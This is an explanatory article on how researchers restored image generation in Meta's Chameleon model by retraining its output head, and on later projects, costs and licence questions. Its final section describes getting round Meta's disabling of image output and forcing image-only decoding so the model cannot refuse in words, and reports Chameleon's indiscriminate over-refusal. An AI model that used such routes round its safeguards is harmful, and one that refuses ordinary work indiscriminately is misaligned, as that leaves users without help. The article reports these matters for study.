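Chern and colleagues trained on 5,859 pictures from the art portion of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images from the web. They put this at about 6 million image tokens on their project page. Each of the 8,192 distinct image tokens therefore appeared about 730 times on average, though patches of plain sky will have been far more common than patches of lettering.

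At every position in a picture, the training program compares the head's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the row *w*ᵢ of every image token. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

Here *h* is the vector from the frozen body, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave token *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and η is a small step size. The correct token's row moves towards *h* and the other rows move away from it, so the correct token will score higher the next time the body produces a similar vector. After training on enough pictures, the row for a patch of brick gives a high score to the vectors the body produces when brick should come next.

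Freezing the body makes this a fairly easy problem, because the total penalty is then a convex function of the rows. It is shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a hollow well above the lowest point. GAIR's ICLR Blogposts article, which rounds the number of images to 6,000, reports that the penalty levelled off after three passes through the data.

The four GPU-hours of training, on eight A100 processors, cover only the successful run. The team also had to find the fault, select the pictures and write the training code, which drew on other people's work on Hugging Face's Transformers library. It did all of this within 20 days of Meta's release.

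The fine-tuning could do little damage to the model's text ability, because GAIR changed neither the body of the model nor the output rows for text tokens. Chern and colleagues published no text benchmarks from before and after the fine-tuning, but their claim that the model kept its text ability is credible given this design.

The evidence for the quality of the pictures is much weaker. The team judged them by eye, and its paper shows about fifteen made from text prompts, including a lake at sunrise, a Tokyo street at night and dinosaurs in Times Square. It also shows four answers that mix text with pictures, such as an illustrated recipe for eggs. The paper gives no scores and no count of failed attempts, and it doesn't explain how the team chose the examples. On the project page, GAIR praised Anole's "exceptional ability to follow nuanced instructions", but in the paper it listed more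 precise instruction-following as future work. In the later ICLR article, it wrote that a version trained on five times as many images still had difficulty following instructions.

Anole did worse in an outside test. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (2024) presents a benchmark for answers that alternate between text and images. Anole scored zero in almost every category of the part that checks whether a model follows the structure the user asked for. The other models that handle text and images in a single network also did badly, so the result doesn't show that Anole's repair was unusually poor. GAIR had trained the image rows on separate pictures, which gave the model no practice in deciding when to switch from text to an image.

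PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, had similar results when it also retrained the output head of Chameleon 7B. The Hugging Face record for its model, *AA-chameleon-7b-base* (2024), begins on 12 September. *Align Anything* (2024), the group's paper, explains that the group did this because Meta hadn't released the parameters with image generation. The Align-Anything guide lists the training data as 4,600 pictures from LAION's art collection, but later refers to the full collection. It also shows three requests for both text and a picture, two of which the repaired model answered with text alone before further training.

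PKU-Alignment also restored image output by retraining the head, which confirms that the result didn't depend on something peculiar to GAIR's set-up. The confirmation isn't fully independent, since Anole was already public and the pictures came from a similar source.

### A larger model and more images

GAIR applied the same procedure and settings to the 34B Chameleon model, and this restored image output as it had in the 7B model. Given identical prompts, the larger model produced more detailed pictures and left out fewer of the things the prompts asked for, such as a sunset in one picture and rising smoke in another. Its overall GenEval score was about 10 percent higher, but the article doesn't give the two scores, so it's unclear whether this is a relative gain or a difference of 0.1 on the scale.

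Both models saw the same images in GAIR's training, so the higher quality of the larger model's images probably came from what it had learned at Meta. Its output head also has longer rows, which could account for some of the gain, but longer rows only help if the body of the model supplies vectors with more information in them.

The team then tried to improve the 7B model with more data. It first raised the number of training images from 6,000 to 30,000, choosing them for quality, and saw no noticeable improvement. The generated pictures were attractive but often left out things the prompt asked for. For example, a prompt for a city at night with sidewalks and pedestrians produced a city without pedestrians.

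It next added 100,000 pictures from JourneyDB, a dataset of images made with the commercial generator Midjourney. Faces became more detailed and waterfalls better shaped, but when a prompt described somebody holding a guitar, the model still left that part out. It also did no better on prompts from JourneyDB, although it had just trained on the matching pictures. Across all these datasets, the model was good at some subjects, such as animals, but remained weak at others, including some in the training data.

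Too little training did cause visible flaws. In one picture from an undertrained model, a horizontal line divides Times Square in half, with one dinosaur above it and another of a similar colour below. GAIR suspects this happens because the model produces patches row by row from the top. If its scores are unreliable, a few bad patches can make the upper half look finished, and the model may then start the scene again underneath. More training removed these breaks but didn't make the model follow prompts much better.

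One would expect a limit of this kind from training only the head, because each row can only assign a score to the vector *h*. If *h* contains no information about a guitar at the place where the guitar should be, no choice of rows will put one there. Once the rows are close to the best possible, training on more pictures can make only small corrections.

It is harder to tell how much of the weakness was in Meta's original model. Chameleon may also have left out guitars and pedestrians with its original head. GAIR could have checked this by comparing the repaired model's GenEval score with the one published for Meta's own version, but the article gives no GenEval score for a 7B model with only a retrained head.

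### Four photographs of faces

From these results, GAIR guessed that the frozen body already held a great deal of knowledge about pictures, and that retraining the head could bring out this knowledge but not add to it. To test this, it used only four pictures of human faces as training data, which could teach the model almost nothing. It started again from Meta's release, which couldn't produce images, and trained the output head on the four pictures until the penalty stopped falling. The model could then generate images of camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys.

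This is the most important result in GAIR's work because it rules out the possibility that fine-tuning taught the model to draw. The original Anole left that possibility open because its 5,859 art pictures covered many subjects. A model can't learn the shape of a camel from four faces, so whatever it used to draw one must have been in the weights that Meta released.

The ability to compose pictures must also have been mostly in the body. Each row of the output head scores one kind of patch and gets information about the picture only through *h*. It can give sandy fur a high score when *h* indicates sandy fur, but it can't determine that a hump belongs above the legs. That requires combining the prompt with all the earlier patches, which only the body does. The image decoder couldn't have supplied the camel either, since it only turns finished tokens into pixels. Meta had therefore blocked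 Chameleon's ability to compose pictures without removing it.

Four pictures also contain far less data than the rows that GAIR was repairing. Their 4,096 image tokens, at 13 bits each, come to 53,248 bits, or about 6.7 kilobytes. The rows take up about 67 megabytes, ten thousand times as much.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability that a model already has and teaching it a new one. Their measure is

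$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where ℓᵢ is the penalty on the *i*-th training example just before the model learns from it, and *L*test is the finished model's average penalty on new examples. The sum shows how much the training data surprised the model along the way. Subtracting the surprise that would remain after training leaves the information that the model absorbed and can apply elsewhere. If the right answers in the training data are random, the result is about zero, because nothing the model memorizes helps it with new examples.

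When a model improves greatly after absorbing very little information, it probably had the ability already. Donoway and colleagues explain why a single example can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and because the model already knows how to add, it can then answer any other sum the same way. Before such training, a hidden ability and a missing one may look the same from outside, as they did with Chameleon.

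Experiments on language models fit this account. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability and training only has to elicit it, a few bits of information in a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the missing performance.

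Chameleon fits the theory only in part. The weights in its output head were wrong, so examples couldn't just show the model which of its existing skills to use. The head had to relearn, at least roughly, which vectors go with which patches. GAIR therefore taught the model a small, rather mechanical part of the task and drew the rest from skills it already had.

### Other explanations for the camels

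Meta's noise may have been weak enough that much of the original head survived. Four pictures can contain at most 4,096 different image tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 patch rows were never the correct answer. Training could only push those rows away from the vectors it processed, which might suppress the worst of the noise but couldn't train a row to score highly at the right times.

The model must then have drawn its camels either mainly from patches that also occur in pictures of faces, such as skin, hair and plain background, or from other patches whose rows were still partly intact. Anyone with the model could check by listing the tokens in a camel picture and counting how many never appeared in the four faces. The count would help show how strong the noise was, but it wouldn't change the conclusion about the body, because even a complete set of undamaged rows doesn't contain the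 layout of a camel.

The demonstration was also small and unblinded. GAIR selected the pictures it published, knew what each was meant to show, and didn't report how many attempts failed. It didn't ask people to identify the subjects without seeing the prompts, and it didn't run GenEval on this version of the model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how often the four-face model succeeded or how its pictures compared with Anole's.

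These weaknesses matter much less for the narrower question of whether Chameleon had learned to generate images at all. A few clear successes are enough to show that it had, however many failures the team left out. Randomly chosen image tokens decode to a meaningless pattern, and picking the best of a thousand such patterns doesn't produce a dog or a wine glass. A generous viewer might accept a brown smear as a camel, but GAIR showed several quite different subjects, and generous viewing is unlikely to explain them all.

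A mistake in the set-up would be more damaging. If the team had started from Anole's weights, the model could have drawn camels without training on the four faces. According to the article, the team started from Chameleon without image generation, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. PKU-Alignment's repair can't settle the matter because it used thousands of pictures. Repeating the four-face test would take little compute, and a useful control would be to use the same four pictures to train the head of a network whose body never learned to produce images. If the argument is right, that network might produce something like a face but not a camel.

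The experiment also covers only a few common subjects. If a developer leaves a kind of picture out of the original training data, repairing the head won't bring it back. Some of the subjects Anole still drew poorly may have been left out this way, or they may just have been rare. The finding that image generation was suppressed applies to composing pictures in general, and Chameleon may never have been able to draw a given subject.

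### Why training everything worked worse

GAIR also trained all of the 7B model's parameters with the same settings and the same 6,000 images, but this version produced only striped pictures. Training all 7 billion parameters did less than training 34 million of them because the damage was in the head, which determines how the body changes when the body is trained too.

During training, the program passes a correction back from the head to the body. For the vector *h*, it points in the direction

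$$\Delta h \propto \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,w_i$$

This correction moves *h* towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of the tokens that the model wrongly favoured. It improves the body when the head is sound, but if the correct token's row is mostly noise, it pushes the body to produce vectors that resemble the noise. Before the head has had time to recover, the 32 layers begin to adapt to it and lose some of what they had learned. If the body is frozen, the correction can't change it, and the head has to adapt to the body.

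Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They took networks that had already learned useful features, attached a new head with random weights, and compared training only the head with training the whole network. Across ten datasets, training the whole network raised average accuracy from 83 to 85 percent on pictures like those in the training data, but lowered it from 66 to 59 percent on pictures of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs.

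Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a simplified two-layer network, for which they could prove the result. Training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves those of other inputs mostly unchanged. The head adapts to the changed features and then makes errors on the unchanged ones. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because the simplified network never does as well on unfamiliar inputs, at any point in training, as one in which only the head is trained.

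Chameleon's case closely resembles this one, since its body was good, its image rows were bad, and 6,000 art pictures cover only a small part of what users might request. But the classifiers became only somewhat less accurate, while Chameleon's pictures failed completely, so distorted features may not be the whole explanation. GAIR used the same settings for both runs, and a step size that suits a damaged head can be much too large for a body that needs hardly any change. The article doesn't report a run with smaller steps. The striped pictures show that this attempt failed, but a more careful one might have repaired the model by training everything at once.

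Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head first and everything else afterwards. In their tests, this improved accuracy by 10 percent on unfamiliar pictures and 1 percent on familiar ones, compared with training everything from the start. Because the head was already good when the body began to change, the corrections passed back to the body were small, and the features moved 10 to 100 times less.

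GAIR later followed the same order with Chameleon, training all of Anole's parameters after it had repaired the head. The penalty had been about 5 when GAIR trained only the head. It now fell to about 0.005, but the first pictures were chaotic. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, a penalty of 5 means the model typically gave the correct next patch a probability of 0.7 percent, and a penalty of 0.005 means 99.5 percent.

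No model should be that certain about a picture it hasn't seen, because many different patches could plausibly come next. The model had most likely memorized its training pictures. It could reproduce those, but a single unexpected patch in a new picture would put it in a situation where nothing it had learned would help. GAIR instead blames the penalty, which scores each patch separately and ignores the picture as a whole. Both explanations could be true.

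To stop the collapse, the team added a second penalty, the reconstruction loss. It converts the model's internal vectors for a picture into the format of the image tokenizer's reference vectors and measures their distance from the original picture's reference vectors. A nearly correct patch therefore gets a smaller penalty than a completely wrong one, whereas the ordinary penalty depends only on the probability of the exact token. In a test with 2,000 images, weighting the new penalty half as much as the ordinary one stopped the collapse, but much higher weights made the pictures too smooth.

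GAIR eventually reached a GenEval score of just over 0.39 with the 7B model by training all its parameters. It describes this as comparable to Meta's unreleased version, for which *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 0.39. Image generation was fully restored by this measure, but GenEval uses only simple prompts, and the ICLR article doesn't specify the data or settings behind the score.

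Chern, Hu and colleagues also tested the new penalty more systematically by training Anole on 50,000 pictures from JourneyDB. The GenEval score was 0.30 with the ordinary penalty alone and 0.33 with both penalties weighted equally. These scores are lower than 0.39 partly because the team left out guidance, which adds a run without the prompt at each step. The 0.03 gain suggests that the new penalty helps, but not that it accounts for most of the restored quality.

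Training the whole model also put its other abilities at risk. After GAIR trained all of Anole's parameters on text alone, the model could only read and write text. Training on a mixture of text answers and images generated from text preserved the model's ability to write text, generate images from text and read images, but it could no longer produce answers that alternate between text and images. The head-only repair had avoided such losses by leaving the rest of the model unchanged. GAIR doesn't report whether retraining the head would have restored image output in the text-only version, so it's unclear whether the text-only training had erased that ability or only suppressed it again.

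## Larger retraining projects and how good the images became

GAIR's best repair of Chameleon 7B scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, about the same as the version Meta didn't release. Other groups trained the released weights for longer and built better image generators than Meta's original. The largest project with a published training time, Lumina-mGPT, scored 0.56 after training for about 1,300 times as many GPU-hours as Anole. Meta's own model didn't score that high, so restoring Chameleon's original ability can't fully explain the result. But these projects all started from the released weights, so the quality of their images still depends a good deal on what Chameleon had already learned.

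### Lumina-mGPT

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published Lumina-mGPT in August 2024. They started from both sizes of Chameleon and described image generation as "absent" from the open version. Meta had only suppressed it, but the distinction mattered little because the project would train on 10 million image-text pairs anyway. Training the 7B model took seven days on 32 A100 processors, or about 5,400 GPU-hours.

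Liu and colleagues don't mention freezing any parameters, so they probably trained the whole network at once, including the damaged rows. When GAIR tried this with 6,000 images, it got only striped pictures. Lumina-mGPT used more than 1,600 times as many images, which may have been enough to repair the head and retrain whatever the noise had damaged in the body. The team also mixed in text conversations and image descriptions so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to write and interpret pictures.

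Meta had trained Chameleon on square pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Liu and colleagues raised the resolution in three stages, using pictures of various shapes with the same areas as squares of 512, 768 and 1,024 pixels a side. Small pictures make short sequences, so in the first stage the model could train on many of them and learn how scenes are composed. The last stage needed fewer pictures because it only had to add fine detail. A square picture of 1,024 pixels a side takes 4,096 tokens, which would fill Chameleon's original context window and leave no room for a prompt.

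When images can have different shapes, the token sequence alone doesn't show where each row ends. A square of 512 by 512 pixels, a wide strip of 1,024 by 256 and a tall one of 256 by 1,024 all become 1,024 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore added height and width tokens at the start of each picture and a marker at the end of every row. The size tokens let the model plan the composition before it generates the first patch. The team also found that the model drew especially heavily on the row markers and the begin-image token while generating a picture.

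Image quality also depends on how the software picks tokens. Choosing among only the five highest-scoring candidates works well for text, but Liu and colleagues found that it produced repetitive, meaningless patterns in pictures, so they used the top 2,000 instead. Someone who repaired Chameleon's head but kept the usual text settings might conclude that the repair had failed.

The team also used guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to the logits:

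$$\ell_{\text{guided}} = \ell + s\,(\ell - \ell')$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit with the prompt, ℓ′ its logit without it, and *s* the strength, which Liu and colleagues normally set to 4. If the prompt mentions a brick wall and raises the logit of a brick token from 2 to 3, guidance raises it to 7. A token with a logit of 3 in both runs stays at 3. To prepare the model to run without a prompt, the team removed the prompt from a tenth of the training examples. Too much guidance made the pictures worse again.

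### How the scores compare

The first six scores in this table are those that Liu and colleagues list. The last three are from later work.

| Model | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Chameleon, Meta's unreleased version | 0.39 |
| Lumina-Next, a diffusion model trained on the same image-text pairs as Lumina-mGPT | 0.46 |
| SDXL | 0.55 |
| Lumina-mGPT | 0.56 |
| SD3-medium | 0.62 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.67 |
| HiDream-I1 | 0.83 |
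| Qwen-Image | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image after reinforcement learning | 0.91 |

By this measure Lumina-mGPT was level with SDXL, a widely used open image generator from 2023, and somewhat behind SD3-medium, released the same month as Chameleon. Lumina-mGPT did well at putting two requested objects in one picture (0.77, against 0.74 for both SDXL and SD3-medium) and badly at counting (0.27, against 0.39 for SDXL and 0.63 for SD3-medium).

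Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since published scores for the same model vary by about that much. Liu and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, a score of 0.40, while Zhou and colleagues give it 0.43. Meta's original Chameleon scored slightly below both figures, so even a perfect restoration would have produced a mediocre image generator.

Open image models have improved a lot since then. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists 0.83 for HiDream-I1 and 0.87 for both Qwen-Image and the new model it presents. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen-Image 0.91 after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

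GenEval is no longer very informative near the top of its scale. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators follow prompts more closely, calls the test "substantially saturated" and prefers a successor, GenEval2. In the paper's audit, the language model GPT-5.5 checked 227 of the method's images that GenEval's automatic evaluator had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. Many of the best models' remaining failures may therefore be evaluator errors. This makes it hard to rank models that score around 0.9, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between them and Lumina-mGPT.

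GenEval also doesn't measure whether a picture looks right. Liu and colleagues include generated pictures of people and animals with badly formed limbs, and they report that high-resolution pictures often took minutes to generate. They attribute the weaker prompt-following to the amount of training data, since SD3 and other leading models had trained on more than a billion image-text pairs.

The Lumina-mGPT paper traces another weakness to Meta's image tokenizer, which sometimes loses fine detail in faces and lettering. But the tokenizer doesn't strictly limit image quality. When the researchers converted a photograph into tokens, had Lumina-mGPT copy it with the instruction "no edit" and decoded the result, the copy sometimes looked better than one made by the tokenizer alone. The transformer may have learned to correct some of the tokenizer's errors.

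### What Meta's weights contributed

Lumina-mGPT scored 0.10 higher than Lumina-Next, which was trained on the same image-text pairs but without Chameleon's weights. That suggests the weights helped, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

*Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on generating pictures that contain long passages of text, reports a cleaner test. The researchers trained the same kind of network twice, once starting from the weights of Llama 2, which had learned only from text, and once from weights adapted from Chameleon. The choice made a significant difference to pictures of natural scenes but hardly any to the rendering of text, and the researchers adopted Chameleon's weights as their default. The knowledge that carried over was therefore about what the world looks like, as one would expect if the released weights still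 contained most of Meta's image training.

This result counts against Liu and colleagues' claim that Chameleon's training on mixed text and images explains why Lumina-mGPT could write short words such as "Hope" and "Brew" into a picture where Lumina-Next failed. They showed only a few examples, and the two models differed in more than their starting weights.

In *Orthus*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2024) got around Meta's block by adding a second output head for images rather than repairing the damaged rows of the original head, which they left unused. The new head is a small diffusion network that turns the vector *h* from the transformer body into a description of the next patch. This description is a list of continuous numbers, so the model no longer has to round each patch. The team also softened the rounding on the input side by replacing the single nearest reference vector with a weighted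 mixture of several.

The first stage froze the transformer body and trained only the new head and the part that takes in images, which together have 0.3 billion parameters. Training on 10,000 pictures took nine hours on eight A100 processors, or 72 GPU-hours, 18 times as many as Anole used. But because the new head needed only the vector *h*, the method would have worked just as well if Meta had deleted the image rows completely.

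In a second stage, Kou and colleagues trained nearly the whole model on a mixture of captioned pictures and questions about images, which raised its GenEval score to 0.58. For comparison, they gave Anole the same training, and it scored 0.43, only about 0.04 higher than Meta's original. Both models began with Meta's transformer body and were trained on the same data in this stage, so the gap of 0.15 between them must come mostly from the new way of handling images.

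Chameleon's token system can do better than 0.43, since Lumina-mGPT kept the tokens and reached 0.56 with more training. Kou and colleagues also had less reason to find the best settings for Anole than for their own model. Still, their comparison shows that most of the improvement over Meta's version required either much more training or new parts, not just re-enabling an ability already in the weights.

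### Mixing text and pictures

Repairing only the output head doesn't teach the model when an answer needs a picture, so PKU-Alignment added a second step in its Align-Anything project. The group first retrained the head on art pictures, producing AA-Chameleon. Align-Anything's guide gives two different counts of these pictures. The group then fine-tuned AA-Chameleon on examples in which both the request and the answer contain text and images.

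The group compared the final model with Anole on 500 requests of this kind and had GPT-4o judge the answers. AA-Chameleon won 240 comparisons, lost 175 and tied 85, a win rate of 57.8 percent excluding ties. If the two models were equally good, a lead this large would occur by chance about once in 700 tries, so the advantage is probably real, though modest.

The result doesn't show that AA-Chameleon drew better pictures. GPT-4o compared answers that combined text and images, so a model could win by including a picture where the other gave only text, or by writing a better recipe to go with its picture. The guide's examples suggest this mattered. When asked to give a bathroom photo a vintage look, the model returned only a vague paragraph before the second step, but an edited photo and a description of the changes afterwards. The test requests may also have resembled AA-Chameleon's training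 data, which would have put Anole at a disadvantage.

### Learning a task from an example

*X-Prompt*, which Sun, Chu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, trained Chameleon to edit and process images. A user can show the model a pair of pictures, such as a rainy street and the same street without rain, and the model makes the same change to a new picture. Several pictures soon fill the model's context window, so the researchers trained it to compress the example into 32 tokens. While generating the new picture, the model can use these tokens but not the original example.

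Training used about 5 million pairs of images and ran for 20,000 steps on 128 A100 GPUs. The paper gives no training time, so the total GPU-hours are unknown.

X-Prompt scored 0.57 on GenEval. Part of the gain came from better captions. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the captions of 500,000 training pictures. According to the supplement to an earlier version, *X-Prompt* (2024), the new captions focused on the positions, colours and numbers of objects. GenEval tests these same properties, so the score may overstate how much the pictures improved in general. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar effect in SD3, where machine-written captions raised the score of a smaller version from 0.433 to 0.498.

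The other part came from practice in describing pictures. Without it, X-Prompt scored 0.49. This practice also helped with editing. A model trained only on before-and-after pairs tended to return the original picture unchanged, and learning to describe the differences made it more likely to carry out the edit. Kou and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in Orthus, which scored 0.56 when trained only to generate images and 0.58 when also trained to read them. These results fit the view that Chameleon uses much of the same knowledge to read and generate images.

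X-Prompt can also do things that Meta's announcement never mentioned, such as estimating the distance of every point in a photograph. To test whether it could pick up a new task from one example, Sun and colleagues removed the training pictures for a few tasks, including rain removal. They scored the results in decibels, with higher scores meaning a closer match to the true picture. On rain removal, the model scored 7.9 without an example and 18.9 with one, while a version trained on the task scored 21.6. The reverse task, adding rain to a clear picture, seems to have remained in the training data, so rain wasn't entirely new to the model. X-Prompt clearly built on Meta's weights, since it took millions of new examples and a new way of presenting them.

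The tokenizer also limited X-Prompt's image quality. According to the 2024 supplement, a 512 by 512 pixel picture encoded and decoded by Chameleon's tokenizer scored 26.3 decibels, against 27.5 for the continuous autoencoder used by SDXL, so Chameleon's squared error was roughly 30 percent higher. Both did better at 1,024 pixels, but according to the supplement, X-Prompt could not use that size because Meta had trained Chameleon only at 512. Lumina-mGPT shows that further training can overcome this. For X-Prompt, that training would have taken a lot of compute, since one 1,024-pixel picture takes up most of its window of 5,120 tokens.

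### Learning a particular person or pet

*Yo'Chameleon* (Nguyen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Adobe Research, taught Anole to recognise and draw a specific subject, such as a user's dog, from three to five photographs. The paper appeared at CVPR, another major computer vision conference, so within a year other researchers were building on the restored model.

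The method leaves nearly all of the model unchanged. It gives the subject a made-up name and learns 32 new input vectors that serve as its description, 16 for drawing the subject and 16 for answering questions about it. Training all the parameters instead quickly made the model lose its general knowledge.

A few photographs of a subject weren't enough to produce good pictures. The team found that about 300 would have matched the quality of full training, but few users have that many, so the team added about 1,000 pictures of similar-looking subjects from LAION-5B. The model could use more of the new vectors for pictures that more closely resembled the real subject, and it could use the full set only for the real photographs.

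A set of vectors that the team trained for both drawing and answering questions did worse at each job than a set trained for that job alone. Sun and colleagues found that reading and drawing help each other, but they trained a large network, which has room for both, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had to fit everything into a few vectors. Drawing a dog takes much more information than recognising one, which may require only its colour and the shape of its ears.

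The method was much better at general resemblance than at human faces. Its pictures of ten people scored 0.212 on a scale where 0.4 or more counts as a good likeness, compared with at most 0.059 for Chameleon when the team put photographs of the person in the prompt. The method captured part of a person's appearance, but usually not enough for a convincing likeness. The tokenizer may account for some of the shortfall, because it loses facial detail before the image reaches the model.

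### What the training cost

The table compares these projects with Meta's original training, using VentureBeat's figure for Meta's GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues list 6 trillion text tokens and 3.5 billion images for the 7B model, apparently counting repeats.

| Project | Images or pairs | GPU-hours | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anole | 5,859 | 4 | Not reported |
| Orthus, first stage | 10,000 | 72 | 0.58 after a second stage |
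| Lumina-mGPT 7B | 10 million | About 5,400 | 0.56 |
| X-Prompt | About 5 million | Not reported | 0.57 |
| Meta's original training | 3.5 billion | More than 5 million for both sizes | 0.39 |

A fairer comparison would use only the 7B model's share. If Meta trained both sizes on the same data, the cost should be roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which gives the smaller model about a sixth of the total, or 850,000 GPU-hours. A standard rule of thumb supports this. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 3.5 billion images at 1,024 tokens each bring the total to 9.6 trillion tokens:

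$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (9.6\times10^{12}) \approx 4\times10^{23}$$

An A100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 900,000 hours for that many operations.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's training of the 7B model that both projects started from cost about $1.7 million. Lumina-mGPT cost about $11,000, or 0.6 percent as much, and Anole's successful run cost $8, or about 0.0005 percent. These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and the work of collecting and captioning pictures. Even so, a student could have paid for Anole's computing, and a university group with a modest grant could have paid for Lumina-mGPT's.

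## What happened after image output was restored

GAIR published Anole openly and explained how it had restored image output. Meta doesn't appear to have objected in public, asked for the model's removal or used the licence against GAIR. A version of Anole was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, and by then Meta researchers had recommended the model to their readers.

### Meta's response

In the Anole paper, Chern and colleagues thank Meta's Chameleon team for releasing the model. They limit Anole to research use and state that its weights "follow the same license as Chameleon". GAIR therefore passed on Meta's terms as required, including the ban on enabling disabled functions, which it had apparently broken by restoring image output. It also published its training code, which could count as a second breach because Meta forbids helping others do what the licence prohibits.

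Meta may have complained to GAIR privately, which would leave no public trace. A successful removal request would have taken the files down, but GAIR's original weights were on Hugging Face in September 2025, its converted version in March 2026, and a version converted by a user named leloy in August 2026. Hugging Face seems unlikely to have refused a request from Meta, since the two companies work closely together. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Hugging Face had software support ready the same day.

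The best evidence that Meta tolerated Anole comes from Meta's own lab. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for marking generated pictures. Four of the five researchers worked at FAIR, one of them as an intern. They needed a version of Chameleon that could produce images and got the weights "directly from the authors". For readers without such access, they suggested Anole and linked to its code, noting that its output quality was "somewhat lower". Meta's researchers were therefore directing readers to a model that GAIR had made, apparently ignoring Meta's ban. These researchers don't decide Meta's legal policy, but Meta would probably have kept the recommendation out of the paper if it had considered Anole a serious breach.

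Meta has not explained why it took no action. A lawsuit against a university group in Shanghai would have been slow and unpopular with researchers, and Meta might have lost, since it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Meta may also have thought Anole did little harm.

The licence terms soon got lost as other people copied the model. In *Anole-7b-v0.1-hf*, leloy labelled the converted version Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and doesn't ban enabling disabled functions. The label was probably wrong, because leloy couldn't grant rights that belonged to Meta. But a user who saw only that page would have had no reason to suspect that Meta allowed only noncommercial research.

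### How widely people used the restored model

Hugging Face shows how many times a model was downloaded in the past month. Dated figures exist for Meta's *chameleon 7b*, GAIR's *Anole 7b*, leloy's conversion of Anole, and another copy of Anole posted by mint-medmax.

| Model | Month before | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B, from Meta | 14 March 2025 | 26,948 |
| Chameleon 7B, from Meta | 27 May 2026 | 226,900 |
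| Anole, converted by leloy | 27 August 2026 | 2,026 |
| Anole, converted by GAIR | 21 March 2026 | 11 |
| Anole, copy from mint-medmax | 12 March 2026 | 6 |

Hugging Face's download counts measure requests for files, not the number of people making them. Monthly downloads of Chameleon 7B rose more than eightfold between the two dates, while the number of Spaces (small web applications hosted on the site) using it rose only from eight to nine. The increase more likely came from automated jobs, such as software tests that fetch the model every time they run, than from a surge of interest in a two-year-old model. Automated jobs could also account for the 2,026 downloads of leloy's version. The very low counts are more informative, since eleven downloads can't have come from more than eleven people.

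The table leaves out GAIR's original upload, *Anole-7b-v0.1*, which has no dated download count. It also leaves out downloads through Meta's email links and copies of Meta's weights that other people posted, such as Ejafa's *chameleon-7b*. The figures don't measure how people used the files. Someone who downloaded Anole may have made thousands of images or none, and some people who downloaded Chameleon may have restored its image output privately.

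Published research is better evidence that people used Anole. Nguyen and colleagues trained it to generate images of particular people and pets, and several other groups used it as a baseline for their own methods. It seems to have become a fairly common research model but to have attracted few users outside research.

One reason may be that it never became easy to run. Hugging Face's reviewers welcomed pull request 32013, which would have added image output to the Transformers library, but it was still open in a copy of the page saved in March 2026. According to Leloy's page, the conversion works only with one particular branch of the library. People who didn't want to install anything could at first try Chern's public demonstration, but in June 2026 its Hugging Face page showed only a "Runtime error".

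### Whether the restored images were safe

Chern and colleagues wrote that they had not aligned Anole's image output "to ensure safety and harmlessness". They asked users to be careful and to report anything worrying. Their paper includes no test of how often the model produces harmful pictures on request, and no other group seems to have published such a test for Anole or Lumina-mGPT.

In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 2,939 harmful requests to models that handle text and images, including the official Chameleon. They rated 99.3 percent of Chameleon's text answers safe, the highest share of any model, mostly because it refused 83 percent of the requests. It was also the least useful model on ordinary questions about pictures, scoring 0.245 against 0.643 for Emu3, another model that turns images into tokens, which they attribute to indiscriminate refusal.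 They couldn't test Chameleon's image output, so the safety rating doesn't apply to a restored model's pictures.

Some of Meta's safety tuning probably remains in Anole. GAIR didn't change the transformer body or the text rows of the output head, so the model may still begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. But a user can run software that allows only image tokens, which prevents the model from refusing in words. Emu3 and Janus-Pro, a model with separate paths for reading and producing images, refused none of the requests for harmful pictures in Peng and colleagues' test. About 29 percent of Emu3's results and 34 percent of Janus-Pro's were unsafe.

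Retraining the whole network could also weaken its refusals in text. Peng and colleagues judged that the text model Qwen2.5 responded safely to 98 percent of harmful text requests, while Bagel, an image-producing model built from it, responded safely to only 51 percent. Lumina-mGPT may also have lost some of Chameleon's refusals, since the text conversations in its training data wouldn't necessarily have preserved them.

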